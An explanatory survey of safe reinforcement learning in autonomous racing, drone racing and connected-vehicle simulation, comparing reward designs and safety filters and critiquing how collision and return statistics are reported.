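In *End2Race*, Qiao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to overtake in a simulator for F1TENTH, a class of one-tenth-scale racing cars. The policy is end-to-end in the robotics sense, taking a laser scan of the surroundings and the car's speed as inputs.

Each scenario lasts eight seconds and starts with an opponent three metres ahead. The opponent follows one of three fixed lines at 40%, 60% or 80% of its normal speed and never tries to block. With 80 starting points, this gives 720 scenarios per track. Training had two stages, both on a model of the Austin circuit:

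1. In the imitation stage, an expert program with a map of the track drove all 720 scenarios. It overtook in 620, stayed behind in 23 and collided in 77. The network learned to copy the runs that had no collision.
2. In the second stage, the network drove the scenarios itself, and PPO adjusted it to earn more reward. The reward at each step was 0.01 for every metre of progress, minus 3 for a collision with the opponent or the edge of the track.

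A collision therefore cancels 300 metres of progress, about four times the distance the finished policy covers in eight seconds. Ignoring discounting and any progress lost after a crash, a manoeuvre that gains 10 metres is worth attempting if its risk of a collision is below 3.3%. The penalty is fixed, and Qiao and colleagues chose the weights by experiment. They set no separate limit on collisions, so even a very low collision rate is not evidence that the policy satisfies a constraint.

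The table shows the results at Hockenheim, one of three test tracks that were not used to train the policy. TinyLidarNet is an earlier learned controller, trained to avoid stationary obstacles. The last column gives the number of collisions per completed pass.

| Method | Overtook | Stayed behind | Collided | Collisions per 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLidarNet | 39.3% | 42.0% | 18.7% | 48 |
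| Expert program | 90.6% | 1.2% | 8.2% | 9 |
| End2Race, imitation only | 66.1% | 12.5% | 21.4% | 32 |
| End2Race, after PPO | 97.1% | 0.4% | 2.5% | 3 |

Qiao and colleagues define safety as the share of scenarios without a collision, so staying behind the opponent counts as safe. TinyLidarNet scores higher on this measure (81.3%) than the imitation policy (78.6%) because it spent so many scenarios behind the opponent, but it had 1.5 times as many collisions per completed pass. The planner Predictive Spliner is a more extreme case. It was the fastest of the earlier methods in solo laps, but it must follow an opponent for a whole lap before trying to pass, so it never attempts a pass within eight seconds. Qiao and colleagues left it out of their head-to-head table, where it could have had a high safety rate without overtaking anyone.

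The imitation policy collided more often than the expert, although it had copied only collision-free runs. Qiao and colleagues attribute this to a lack of examples of recovering from mistakes. Training with PPO fixed most of the problem. Across all four tracks, the final policy had a safety rate of 97.1% to 98.1% and overtook in 96.1% to 97.5% of scenarios, better than the expert on both measures.

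Some of this improvement may come from speed. In solo laps at Austin, the final policy averaged 8.7 m/s, compared with 6.7 for the expert, whose top speed was capped at 7.5. A faster car can spend less time alongside its opponent, so the results don't separate the effect of better decisions from that of higher speed.

Early in PPO training, the safety rate rose sharply while the overtaking rate fell. The car started to overtake more often only later. As in the speed-limit tasks, a good safety score early in training can be misleading.

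They also tested the policy on the three unseen tracks against an unfamiliar opponent, which ran Follow the Gap, a simple program that steers towards the widest opening. The final policy overtook in 85.7% of these scenarios and collided in 8.3%. The expert collided less often, in 6.1%, but overtook in only 59.6%, partly because it could not catch the fastest opponents. The scenarios were longer and began with the cars further apart, so the new opponent may not explain all of the increase in the final policy's collisions.

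### Overtaking with physical cars

Qiao and colleagues ran all their races in simulation. In *Accelerating Real-World Overtaking in F1TENTH Racing Employing Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2025), Steiner, van der Spuy and colleagues trained a policy in simulation against four Follow the Gap cars and then raced it on a physical track. The reward grows with progress, shrinks near obstacles and during sharp steering changes, and includes a penalty of 25 for any collision. They removed an early bonus for overtaking because the car drove badly with it when no opponent was directly ahead.

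In simulation, the policy overtook in 88% of 300 runs, compared with 55% for a policy trained without opponents. All the remaining runs ended in a crash, so training with opponents reduced the collision rate from 45% to 12%. On the physical track, the success rates were 87% and 56%, but some of the failures there were timeouts without a crash.

The physical opponents drove at no more than 0.75 m/s, half the overtaking car's speed limit. Qiao and colleagues found that the policy collided in their simulator at speeds even slightly above 2 m/s, so its success rate is weak evidence of how it would perform in faster races. Neither this system nor End2Race has a safety filter, though researchers have tested one in F1TENTH overtaking.

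All the methods that Steiner and colleagues tested on the physical track did better against learned opponents than against Follow the Gap. The learned opponents helped avoid collisions while being overtaken. A policy's collision rate can therefore fall simply because its opponent drives more carefully.

### Drones trained in a league

In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained quadrotors (drones with four propellers) to race in groups of up to four. Their method, league play, trains one drone at a time against a changing set of opponents. With 75% probability, the opponents are earlier versions of the learner, with recent versions appearing more often. Otherwise, they come from a fixed pool of 20 policies. Four of these were trained alone and ignored other drones, and the other 16 came from drones trained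 together in a group of four.

The reward is 1 for each metre of progress towards the next gate, plus a small bonus for race position, minus penalties for rotating fast, flying close to an opponent and colliding. At 20 m/s, a drone earns up to 0.4 per time step for progress. The closeness penalty begins when an opponent is 20 cm away, at only about 0.001 per step. It exceeds the progress reward only within about 12 cm, and the simulator counts a collision at 10 cm. The drones therefore have little direct incentive to keep a wide gap. However, a collision usually ends the episode, which is an implicit penalty like the one in Learn-to-Race.

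When Geles and colleagues raised the weight on closeness, the drones flew more safely but more slowly. They chose a weight of 0.01. At that weight, drones completed just over 89% of the course on average when four copies of a policy raced each other. As with End2Race, the weight sets a trade-off but doesn't guarantee a particular collision rate. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) similarly adjusts the weights on collisions and overtaking to make a Gran Turismo agent more aggressive or more timid. In Pasumarti and colleagues' drone races, a drone gains 10 points for passing a gate in the lead and loses only 2 for a race-ending crash, so the deterrent is again mostly that the race ends early.

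Geles and colleagues compared league play with other kinds of training in 64,000 simulated four-drone races. Policies trained alone had the fastest average lap, 4.93 seconds against 4.96 for league play, and won the most races. But they failed to finish most of their races, usually because they hit an opponent. Geles and colleagues acknowledge that the faster, riskier policies may still be preferable when only first place counts.

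In another test, each policy flew alone and against copies of itself, in groups of up to eight. The average crash rate was 78.0% for policies trained alone and 23.3% for those trained with league play. This test is especially hard for policies trained alone, because identical copies take the same line. With four drones, the chance of a collision at the first gate was 85%. These policies also received no information about other drones, so the comparison changes both what the policy can observe and the opponents it trains against.

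Drones that trained in a group of four could observe each other and almost never collided with their training partners. But when each policy raced copies of itself, the drones completed only about 60% of the race on average. League-play drones completed about 90% in races of four and 56% in races of eight. Observing opponents is therefore not enough if a policy has learned to avoid only the drones it trained with.

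### The physical drone races

The physical races used a 75-metre circuit with seven gates. The human pilot was Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss national champion. The completion rate is the average share of gates a drone passed out of the 21 in a three-lap race. The race counts are calculated from the number of flights and the number of drones per race.

| Format | Races | League-play completion | Champion's completion | Contacts between racers |
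|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time trials | 13 league-play, 10 champion | 100% | 100% | None possible |
| Two autonomous drones | 3 | 100% | – | No separate count |
| Three autonomous drones | 3 | 100% | – | No separate count |
| Four autonomous drones | 3 | 90.87% | – | No separate count |
| One drone against the champion | 5 | 100% | 53.33% | 1 with the champion |
| Three drones against the champion | 4 | 91.67% | 58.33% | None with the champion, at least 1 between drones |

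Completion is the share of gates passed, which can be higher than the share of drones that finished. In the four-drone races, 90.87% corresponds to 229 of 252 gates, so the drones missed 23. One drone can miss at most 21, so at least two of the 12 flights ended early and at most 83% finished. Drones can also make contact and still reach full completion. The autonomous drone finished all five one-on-one races, including the one in which it touched the champion's drone. Geles and colleagues do not say who was at fault.

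The champion finished every time trial but, on average, completed only about half of each one-on-one race. He said that falling behind early forces a pilot to take more risks, and Geles and colleagues observed him making aggressive manoeuvres as he tried to catch up. The autonomous drone was usually in front, where a collision with its only opponent is unlikely, so its perfect completion rate is weak evidence that it can avoid other drones. It also received every drone's position and speed from a motion-capture system, while the champion relied on a video feed from his own drone.

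### What a few races can prove

Suppose a drone completes 20 independent races without a collision. If its true collision rate per race is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^20. Setting that probability to 5% gives the highest collision rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139

A policy that collides in about 14% of its races would still have a clean record in one set of 20 races out of 20. The limit for other numbers of races follows in the same way:

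| Races without a collision | Highest compatible collision rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

Drones in the same race do not give independent results, so the upper limit on the crash rate has to be calculated from races rather than flights. The two-drone and three-drone formats had 15 flights and no crash that ended a race. Treating the flights as independent would give an upper limit of 18%, but they came from only six races, which give a limit of 39%. The one-on-one format had one contact in five races, which is compatible with a true contact rate as high as 66%.

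Simulation can provide thousands of races, but a simulated collision rate may not hold on a real track. Pasumarti and colleagues report that a policy trained alone had no collisions in simulation but did collide in physical flights. The rate may also change if future opponents behave differently from those in the test. The competitively trained policy in the same study won most of its physical races, but it crashed in all three against a policy that lost to every other opponent. It already had a clear lead in two of those races, and the researchers attribute the crashes to the weaker drone's unexpected behaviour.

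## Tests with and without a safety filter

Because a safety filter is separate from the policy, researchers can run the same trained policy with the filter, without it, or with a different filter. If nothing else changes, any difference in results beyond chance comes from the filter. Comparing two training methods is harder because each produces a different policy.

The test has to measure task progress as well as safety, since a filter that always braked would prevent most crashes but never finish a race. Using the same random seeds for every filter helps because each then starts from the same positions. Counting how often the filter intervenes is also useful, since a filter that changes half of all actions controls much of the driving.

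### One decision with each kind of filter

A reachability filter estimates how close the car would come to failure if it drove as safely as possible from now on. This estimate is the safety value. Chen, Francis and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision*, built a racing system called SAGE around such a filter. Its safety value approximates the car's smallest future distance to the edge of the track, in metres. At each time step:

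1. The racing policy proposes a steering angle and an acceleration.
2. A neural network called the safety critic estimates the safety value if the car takes that action.
3. If the value is at or above a threshold ε, the car carries out the proposal.
4. If the value is below ε, a second policy, trained only for safety, chooses the action instead.

In one of the paper's examples, the car is 4.10 m from the edge but its safety value is only 2.88. The critic estimates that even the safest driving would bring the car about 1.2 m closer to the edge. Because 2.88 is below the threshold ε = 3, the safety policy takes over. In another example, the car is 6.89 m from the edge with a safety value of 6.83, so it takes the proposed action.

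A CBF filter usually makes smaller corrections, because it changes the proposed action only as much as needed to keep its barrier value h (here positive when the robot is safe) from falling too fast. In the simplest case, the filter can set the robot's velocity directly, and h is the robot's distance to an obstacle. The robot may then approach the obstacle at a speed of at most αh, where the designer chooses the constant α.

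Suppose h is 0.5 m and α is 2 per second, so the filter allows an approach speed of at most 1 m/s. The policy outputs a velocity of 3 m/s towards the obstacle and 1 m/s sideways. The filter reduces the approach speed to 1 m/s and keeps the sideways speed unchanged. SAGE's filter would instead have discarded the whole action and switched to the safety policy.

### SAGE and a filter that stopped helping

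Chen and colleagues tested SAGE at Thruxton in Learn-to-Race, where leaving the track ends the episode. They first built a fixed filter from a kinematic bicycle model, a simple set of equations for how a car moves that ignores tyre grip. To test the filter alone, they attached it to a program that drove at random. This random driver covered 0.5% of a lap without the filter. With the filter and a threshold of 4.2 m, it covered 64% at about 12 km/h, according to their results table, although their text gives a figure above 80%. Because the random driver never learns, nearly all the progress came from the filter.

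They then trained three systems for 250,000 steps with five seeds each. The first was plain SAC. The second, SafeSAC, combined SAC with the fixed filter, and the third was SAGE, whose filter learns during training. Early on, SAC completed about 5% of a lap and SafeSAC close to 80%. These were the final results, including an extra version of SafeSAC with a lower threshold:

| Method | Threshold | Lap completed | Average speed |
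|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | No filter | 61.6% ± 38.6 | 48.0 km/h |
| SafeSAC | 4.2 m | 49.1% ± 41.7 | 33.8 km/h |
| SafeSAC | 3.0 m | 25.7% ± 11.3 | 49.7 km/h |
| SAGE | 3.0 m | 79.9% ± 23.2 | 53.3 km/h |

SafeSAC outperformed SAC early in training but had lost its lead by the end. At first it drove at less than 10 km/h, because the fixed filter braked hard whenever the safety value fell below the threshold. At that speed, the simple bicycle model was accurate enough to keep the car on the track. The policy then learned to drive faster and to avoid triggering the filter. When triggered, the filter braked as hard as possible and steered towards the centre of the track, which is the safest response under that model. At racing speed, this made the tyres lose grip and the car spin.

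In theory, a safety value doesn't depend on the policy, because it describes what the safest possible driving could achieve from a given state. One filter should therefore work with any policy. This can fail in practice, as it did with SafeSAC, whose policy started reaching states in which the filter's model was wrong. Testing the filter with an early policy would have been a poor way to predict how it would work with a later one.

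SAGE's filter kept learning as the car got faster, and it recovered more smoothly from risky positions. But SAGE and SafeSAC differ in more than whether the filter learns. SafeSAC's filter received the car's exact position and heading, while SAGE's used the camera image and speed. SAGE also learned from every step, whereas SafeSAC's policy learned only from steps where the filter did not intervene. The lower threshold doesn't explain SAGE's advantage, since SafeSAC did worse with the same threshold. SAGE's final lead over plain SAC is less certain, because 18 percentage points is small given how much the five seeds vary.

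SAC, SafeSAC and SAGE each trained their own policy, so the final scores combine the filter's effects during and after training. Testing the trained SafeSAC car with the filter off would have separated the two effects.

### Learning from distances instead of collisions

SAGE's safety critic also receives more information than the cost signals in earlier sections provide. After each step, it moves its estimate towards this target:

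target = (1 − γ) × distance now + γ × min(distance now, estimated safety value at the next step)

If γ = 0.9 and a car is 4 m from the edge with a next safety value of 2, the critic's target is 0.4 + 1.8 = 2.2. The critic can learn from such targets that a position is risky without the car ever leaving the track. A binary collision cost would be 0 both for this car and for one 10 cm from the edge, so a critic that learns only from such costs needs actual failures to distinguish the two positions.

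Chen and colleagues compared this distance-based rule with two rules that learn from binary failures, using two small control problems in which the safe states are known exactly. The distance-based rule separated safe from unsafe states almost perfectly on both problems, while the others did less well. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rule had access to more information, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the rule itself. Many cars can realistically measure distances, but if a benchmark gives one method distances and another only collisions, the results partly reflect the difference in signals.

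In Safety Gym, a version of SAGE built on PPO had far fewer violations than CPO and PPO-Lagrangian but did worse on the task. SAGE has no equivalent of a cost limit, which would allow a few violations in exchange for a higher return.

### Three filters for the same racing policy

*Winning a Won Game* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) held the policy fixed and changed only the safety filter. The policy was a planner that samples many possible manoeuvres and favours the best. It drove both a simulated F1TENTH car and its opponent, but only the first car had a filter. Each filter was tested on the same 1,000 seeds.

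Each race lasted two laps. An overtake counted only after the car had stayed ahead for five seconds, and then a new opponent appeared somewhere in front. After a collision, the simulator held the car in place for three seconds before returning it to the centre of the track.

All three filters used the CBF approach with learned values, but they required different things:

- The avoid-only filter required that the car could keep clear of the walls and the opponent.
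- The reach-avoid filter required that the car could get about one car length ahead of the opponent without a collision on the way. It required nothing afterwards.
- The strict reach-avoid-stay filter required that the car could get ahead without a collision, then stay ahead and avoid collisions indefinitely.

The strict filter learns two values in sequence. The first covers cars that are already ahead and estimates the worst future value of either their clearance or their lead. The second covers cars that are still behind, and counts a leading position as a success only if the first value indicates that the car can hold it. Otherwise, the position counts as a failure, like hitting a wall. For example, a car might pass its opponent by entering a corner too fast to make the turn. The reach-avoid filter would count getting ahead as a success, but the strict filter would not allow the move.

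During a race, the strict filter uses the second value until the car has a lead it can keep, and then switches to the first. At each step, it picks the action closest to the planner's that doesn't let the current value fall too quickly.

| Filter | Races without a collision (95% interval) | Overtakes per race | Two-lap time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid-only | 98.2% (97.2–98.9) | 1.00 | 111.4 s |
| Reach-avoid | 56.8% (53.7–59.8) | 3.59 | 116.4 s |
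| Strict reach-avoid-stay | 98.0% (96.9–98.7) | 9.63 | 97.4 s |

The car could overtake more often without crashing in many more races, although both increased together in the first two rows. In the third row, the strict filter was about as safe as the avoid-only filter, and the car made nearly ten times as many overtakes and finished 13% sooner. The avoid-only filter left the car stuck behind slower opponents because its requirement did not distinguish following from passing, not because passing was too dangerous.

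The reach-avoid car was the slowest of the three, although it overtook more often than the avoid-only car. Oh and colleagues explain that it could collide just after getting ahead, or lose the lead and compete for position, which slowed both cars.

The filters also differ clearly in collisions relative to overtakes. The avoid-only filter had 18 races with a collision and 1,000 overtakes, or 1.8 such races per 100 overtakes. The figure is 12 for reach-avoid and 0.2 for strict reach-avoid-stay. These figures undercount collisions if some races had several, because the safe rate only records whether a race had any.

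The result doesn't rule out every trade-off between safety and speed. The strict filter still had collisions in 20 races, and a more cautious version might prevent some of them but make fewer overtakes. Oh and colleagues note that the mathematical guarantees, which apply to exact values, don't automatically extend to learned ones. The comparison also leaves out the planner without a filter, so it shows how the filters differ but not how many collisions each one prevented.

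The strict filter serves the racing goal as well as safety, because its values include the lead over the opponent. In a second experiment, a four-legged robot had to cross a 25 cm gap using a policy that only walked towards the far side. In 1,000 simulated attempts with each filter, it reached the far side 0.8% of the time with the avoid-only filter and 89.7% with the strict one. The walking policy was the same in both cases, so the strict filter supplied the jump. A useful comparison for the strict filter would be a racing planner rewarded for holding the lead, combined with an avoid-only filter.

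### Connected vehicles on familiar and unfamiliar roads

A safety filter for several cars must account for neighbours that are all choosing actions at once. In *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026) simulated 16 cars on a roundabout and 12 at an intersection, using maps of real roads in Aachen, Germany. The cars broadcast their positions, speeds and routes to each other.

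The tests began with 30 trained policies and no filter. There were five seeds for each of three safety rewards on each of two maps. The first reward penalised a short time to collision. The second penalised actions that broke a barrier condition checked only one step ahead, an approach that Xu and Alrifaee (2026) proposed in *Beyond Safety Filtering* to teach safety without running a filter. The third covered a longer horizon, up to the point where every car had braked to a stop. Each policy drove on the map it had trained on and on the other one.

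| Safety reward | Collisions per km, own map | Collisions per km, unseen map | Vehicles per second, own map | Vehicles per second, unseen map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0.86 | 1.27 | 1.08 | 0.92 |
| One-step barrier | 0.71 | 1.61 | 1.03 | 0.80 |
| Barrier until standstill | 0.05 | 0.59 | 1.05 | 0.91 |

Throughput is the rate at which cars reached their exits, in vehicles per second. The third reward produced by far the safest policies on the training map at almost the same throughput, but their collision rate was about 12 times as high on the unseen map as on the training map. A test on the training map alone would not have shown this difference.

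For the filter comparison, Xu and colleagues used ten policies from early in training, chosen because they drove fast and collided often. Each policy drove on both maps with three seeds, for a total of 60 runs per filter, each lasting one simulated minute. They pooled the results from the two maps.

Many existing filters check only the next step, so they can intervene too late. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a stationary one and the filter lets the gap shrink by up to 20% per step. The car covers 1.4 m in each 0.1 s step, so the filter doesn't require braking until the gap is below 7 m. At the study's maximum braking of 6 m/s², the car needs about 16 m to stop, so by then no safe action may be left.

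The new filter, BH-CBF, predicts what would happen if each car took its proposed action for one step and then braked to a standstill along its route. It finds the smallest gap during that manoeuvre and limits how much this gap may shrink between steps. If the cars could brake safely before the step, they can still do so after it, so the filter always has a safe action available. Each car runs its own filter, and the filters split the permitted shrinkage between each pair of cars so that two moves that are acceptable separately can't together cause a collision.

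| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs that lost the guarantee | Fallbacks per 1,000 steps | Vehicles per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 of 60 | – | 0.87 |
| One-step, simplified lanes | 1.22 | 60 of 60 | – | 0.75 |
| One-step, exact shapes | 0.61 | 60 of 60 | – | 0.91 |
| Best one-step filter | 0.25 | 60 of 60 | – | 1.12 |
| Backup CBF | 0 | 14 of 60 | 3.3 | 1.19 |
| Model predictive shielding | 0 | 0 of 60 | 65.7 | 1.18 |
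| BH-CBF | 0 | 0 of 60 | 3.3 | 1.20 |

A run lost the guarantee if the cars ever reached a state from which the standard braking manoeuvre would have broken a required clearance. In a fallback, the filter switched a car to that manoeuvre. Backup CBF is an earlier method that looks ahead over a fixed period. Model predictive shielding makes almost the same check as BH-CBF, but if an action fails, it brakes instead of looking for a nearby safe action.

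The filters that checked multiple steps ahead prevented every collision on both maps, including the unfamiliar one. Looking further ahead mattered more than representing the cars' shapes precisely. When Xu and colleagues limited BH-CBF to checking only one step but kept the cars' exact shapes, there were 0.61 collisions per km. When they kept the long look-ahead and simplified the shapes, there were none.

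The last three filters did equally well on collisions. The other columns show that backup CBF lost its guarantee in nearly a quarter of the runs but still avoided a collision in them. Shielding kept its guarantee but braked about 20 times as often as BH-CBF. The extra braking hardly affected throughput here, although it would probably matter to passengers.

BH-CBF also raised throughput by 38%, because a car that collided had to start a new route and never reached its exit. As in the F1TENTH races, the filter improved safety without reducing progress. But these policies drove poorly, and a filter helps less when a policy rarely crashes. The filter's settings still involve a trade-off between caution and throughput. The most cautious of the four values tested reduced throughput from 1.20 to 1.02 vehicles per second without improving safety, because there were already no collisions.

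The zeros depend heavily on the simulator. BH-CBF predicts each car's movement with the same kinematic bicycle model that the simulator uses to move the cars, so its predictions are exact. SafeSAC's filter used a similar model in a more realistic simulator, where the car spun. BH-CBF's guarantee also assumes that every car cooperates and that messages arrive reliably and without delay. The experiment is therefore good evidence that BH-CBF works when its assumptions hold, but much weaker evidence that it would work on real roads.

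Xu and colleagues also replaced 1,264 recorded human drivers on the roundabout with filtered policies, after some further training. The median journey fell from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds, with no collisions. However, there were two problems that collision counts and throughput don't measure. The ride was much rougher, with nearly four times the human level of jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes). The filter also ignores right of way, so a car could pull out in front of another and force it to brake, as long as both could still stop safely.

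### Training with a filter and driving without one

A filter can also run during training, so that the robot makes fewer dangerous mistakes while it learns. The policy may then come to depend on the filter to correct its errors.

In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) tested this with a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. During training, a CBF filter corrected each proposed velocity before the robot moved, as in the 3 m/s example above. They also tried a safety reward, which penalised the policy for proposing actions that broke the barrier condition or were far from the filter's correction. The table gives success rates over 1,000 random test layouts.

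| Used in training | Tested with the filter | Tested without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | – | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

With the filter running, the two policies that had trained with it were almost equally successful. Without it, the filter-only policy failed in most layouts and did worse than the policy trained with no safety measures. The filter-only policy had never been penalized for proposing an unsafe action, because the filter corrected the action before it was carried out. The policy trained without safety measures had hit obstacles during training and lost reward for it.

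The safety reward fixed most of this problem by penalising unsafe proposals even when the filter stopped them. In the test without a filter, the policy trained with both the reward and the filter was only 0.8 percentage points better than the one trained with the reward alone, a gap too small to mean much over 1,000 layouts. The filter helped more clearly during training, when it prevented violations and sped up learning. It may also have made the policy more robust. When Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the robot's movement in training and testing, the policy trained with both succeeded 91.7% of the time without a filter, compared with 87.6% for the reward-only policy.

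Xu and colleagues found a similar benefit for connected vehicles. They trained the ten unsafe policies further with BH-CBF running, and subtracted reward in proportion to how much the filter changed each action. The policies had no collisions during this training. When tested afterwards without the filter, they had 0.04 collisions per km, compared with 0.89 in the same test before the extra training. (The 1.39 in the filter comparison comes from a different set of runs.) Their throughput rose from 0.86 to 1.02 vehicles per second, so they had not become safer by stopping.

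Training without a filter, using the barrier-until-standstill reward, lowered collisions by about as much, but the cars had 0.96 collisions per km while they learned. The choice between these two methods therefore depends mainly on whether crashes during training matter.

The BH-CBF filter also changed fewer of the policies' actions after the extra training, 6.1% compared with 13.7% before. Both versions were collision-free with the filter on, so collision counts from those tests could not have shown that the policies themselves had improved. The drop in changed actions suggests that they had, but only a test without the filter measures how safely a policy drives on its own.

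Yang and colleagues removed the filter because they wanted to run their policies on a humanoid robot, where noisy sensors make it hard to give a filter the robot's exact state. The robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without one. In the simulated navigation test, however, removing the filter from the policy trained with both measures raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%.

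## Why end-to-end training results are hard to interpret

When training adjusts a whole system by its final reward and cost, reporting only the return and cost rarely shows which part made the system safer (the attribution problem). Researchers can switch off a safety filter after training to see how the policy drives without it, but most other changes to a training method can't be switched off because their effects are built into the finished policy.

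End-to-end training results are hard to interpret because the parts of training affect each other. Suppose a team gives a racing car an extra reward for staying near the middle of the track. The car tries different manoeuvres, so it learns from different experience and leaves the track more or less often. The change in off-track cost then moves the multiplier on that cost, which changes the policy again. If the episode cost falls from 40 to 20, the car may have learned to corner better, or it may just have slowed down because the multiplier settled at a higher value, and the return and cost could be the same in both cases.

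Even the type of policy can change both reward and cost. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) compares SAC's usual policy, which draws each action from a bell curve, with a diffusion policy, which refines random noise into an action and has its own training algorithm. Under the same limit on expected cost, the diffusion policy earned more reward at a lower cost. Researchers who introduced a diffusion policy and a new safety method together could easily credit the safety method with this improvement.

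### Image scores in the reward and the multiplier

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, added a component to PPO-Lagrangian meant to give the learner some warning of a crash, because the usual collision cost stays at 0 until contact. They then tested several explanations for the results.

They used CLIP, an existing neural network that measures how well an image matches a sentence. It compared pictures of the car with four positive descriptions and four negative ones, such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". Each picture received a positive and a negative score between 0 and 1. Training didn't change CLIP, and the policy never saw the pictures, because it drove from numerical readings. The scores could affect the policy only during training, by two routes:

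1. The positive score added a bonus to the reward at each step: training reward = task reward + 0.1 × confidence × positive score.
2. The average negative score added a term to the multiplier's update, so that λ responded to (J_C − d) + 0.01 × (average negative score − 0.5).

Confidence is close to 0 when the two scores are nearly equal and close to 1 when they are far apart, regardless of which score is higher. The full method uses both routes and the confidence weighting. Tetteh and Fleming also trained versions without some of these parts. The cost signal and the limit of 25 were the same in all the main comparisons.

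### The FormulaOne task

Most of the diagnostic tests use FormulaOne, a task from Safety-Gymnasium. A car with continuous steering and throttle follows a walled track and must reach seven goals in order. It earns reward for getting closer to the current goal and a bonus of 10 for reaching it. An episode lasts 40 seconds (1,000 steps of 0.04 seconds).

The task has three levels. Level 0 has no barriers, and hitting a wall adds nothing to the cost. Level 1 has 200 barriers in two regions of the track, and hitting a barrier or a wall adds 1 to the cost. Level 2, called FormulaOne-L2, also has 200 barriers, but they are about ten times as dense near the goals as elsewhere, so the car meets most of the danger in the places it is rewarded for reaching.

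According to Safety-Gymnasium's *FormulaOne* documentation page, each episode starts at a random one of seven checkpoints, with the car facing a random direction and the next checkpoint as its goal. Based on the listed coordinates, the two closest checkpoints are about 9 units apart. The car senses goals and barriers with simulated lidar (a distance sensor) that reaches at most 3 units, so it probably can't detect its first goal from the start. This may partly explain why the task is so hard.

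### Low cost from cars that went nowhere

Tetteh and Fleming tested 20 policies on FormulaOne-L2 for 50 episodes each. The car did not complete any of the seven stages in any of the 1,000 episodes. The table gives averages for the six methods, with path length and progress in the simulator's distance units. Progress is how much closer the car got to its current goal. "10 updates" refers to a PPO setting discussed below.

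| Method | Path length | Progress | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5.69 | 2.29 | 1.45 | 342.0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, 10 updates | 3.47 | 1.05 | 0.63 | 85.8 |
| CPO | 2.23 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 38.9 |
| CLIP bonus only | 1.91 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 21.6 |
| CLIP bonus and multiplier term | 2.14 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 22.6 |
| Full method | 2.31 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 15.7 |

Judged by cost alone, the full method is the safest of the six and well within the limit of 25. But its cars got only 0.4 units closer to a goal that was probably at least 9 units away.

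Across the six methods, average cost correlates strongly with path length (0.98) and progress (0.99). Tetteh and Fleming conclude that lower cost on this task largely reflects less movement. They note that PPO and PPO-Lagrangian, which travelled furthest and had the highest costs, account for much of the correlation. Movement explains only part of the difference in cost, however. The other four methods have path lengths between 1.91 and 2.31, but their costs differ by a factor of 2.5. Across individual episodes from trained policies, the correlation between cost and path length is only 0.38.

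Whether the full method looks safer than the other two CLIP versions depends on how distance is measured. Its cost per unit of path is 6.8, compared with 10.5 and 11.3 for the others, but all three have a cost of about 40 per unit of progress. The full method's cars may have avoided some collisions by wandering through clear parts of the track instead of heading for the goal.

One of the 20 policies was untrained because its run had saved only the initial network, and its average cost was 308. Tetteh and Fleming excluded it from the averages above. Including it would have raised the average cost of the bonus-only version from 21.6 to 117.1, so the file-saving error could have affected the comparison more than any of the new components.

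### A return made almost entirely of bonus

Task return would normally show that the cars were barely moving, but the returns logged during training included the CLIP bonus. The full method's logged return averaged 31.8 over the last ten epochs (rounds of 20,000 training steps). When Tetteh and Fleming tested the finished policies without the bonus, the return averaged 0.06.

These two figures come from different episodes, since the policies explored during training but not in the test. The bonus can also be subtracted directly from the training returns. A version of CPO with the CLIP bonus had a return of 63.9 at the end of training, of which 63.6 was bonus and about 0.2 was task reward. The positive score averaged about 0.64 and this version had no confidence weighting, so the bonus was about 0.1 × 0.64 per step, or 64 over 1,000 steps, whether or not the car made progress.

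A change in how researchers calculate the bonus can look like a large improvement in driving. Another version of CPO, which scored the positive and negative descriptions jointly, had a return of only 21.6. Without the bonuses, the two versions' returns differed by less than 0.1, and which was higher depended on how many epochs were averaged.

A significance test would not have caught the problem. Tetteh and Fleming compared the full method's logged return of 31.8 with 0.45 for a version without the bonus, and obtained the smallest p-value possible with that number of runs. The difference in logged return was real, but it came from the bonus counted in the full method's return.

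### Two baselines with opposite conclusions

Tetteh and Fleming had two sets of ordinary PPO-Lagrangian runs on FormulaOne-L2. In one, PPO made 10 update iterations on each batch of experience and λ started at 0. In the other, PPO made 40 and λ started at 0.001, as in the full method. The two sets also used different seeds. All the policies drove in the same 20 test scenarios:

| Method | Seeds | Catastrophe rate | Episode violation rate |
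|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian, 10 updates | 3 | 18.3% | 26.7% |
| Full method | 5 | 8.0% | 18.0% |
| PPO-Lagrangian, 40 updates | 2 | 2.5% | 17.5% |

The full method's catastrophe rate is 10.3 percentage points lower than the first baseline's and 5.5 points higher than the second's. Both baselines can accurately be called PPO-Lagrangian, so researchers who ran only one of them could have reported either a clear safety gain or a clear safety loss, depending on which they ran.

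The second baseline is the fairer one because it uses the same settings as the full method. Ji and colleagues also use these settings for PPO-Lagrangian in the library they released with Safety-Gymnasium. But this baseline has only two seeds, and its catastrophe rate of 2.5% is one episode out of 40. The result also depends on when the cost is measured. Over the last ten epochs, the second baseline had an average cost of 41.4, compared with 22.5 for the full method, but the two were almost equal in the final epoch.

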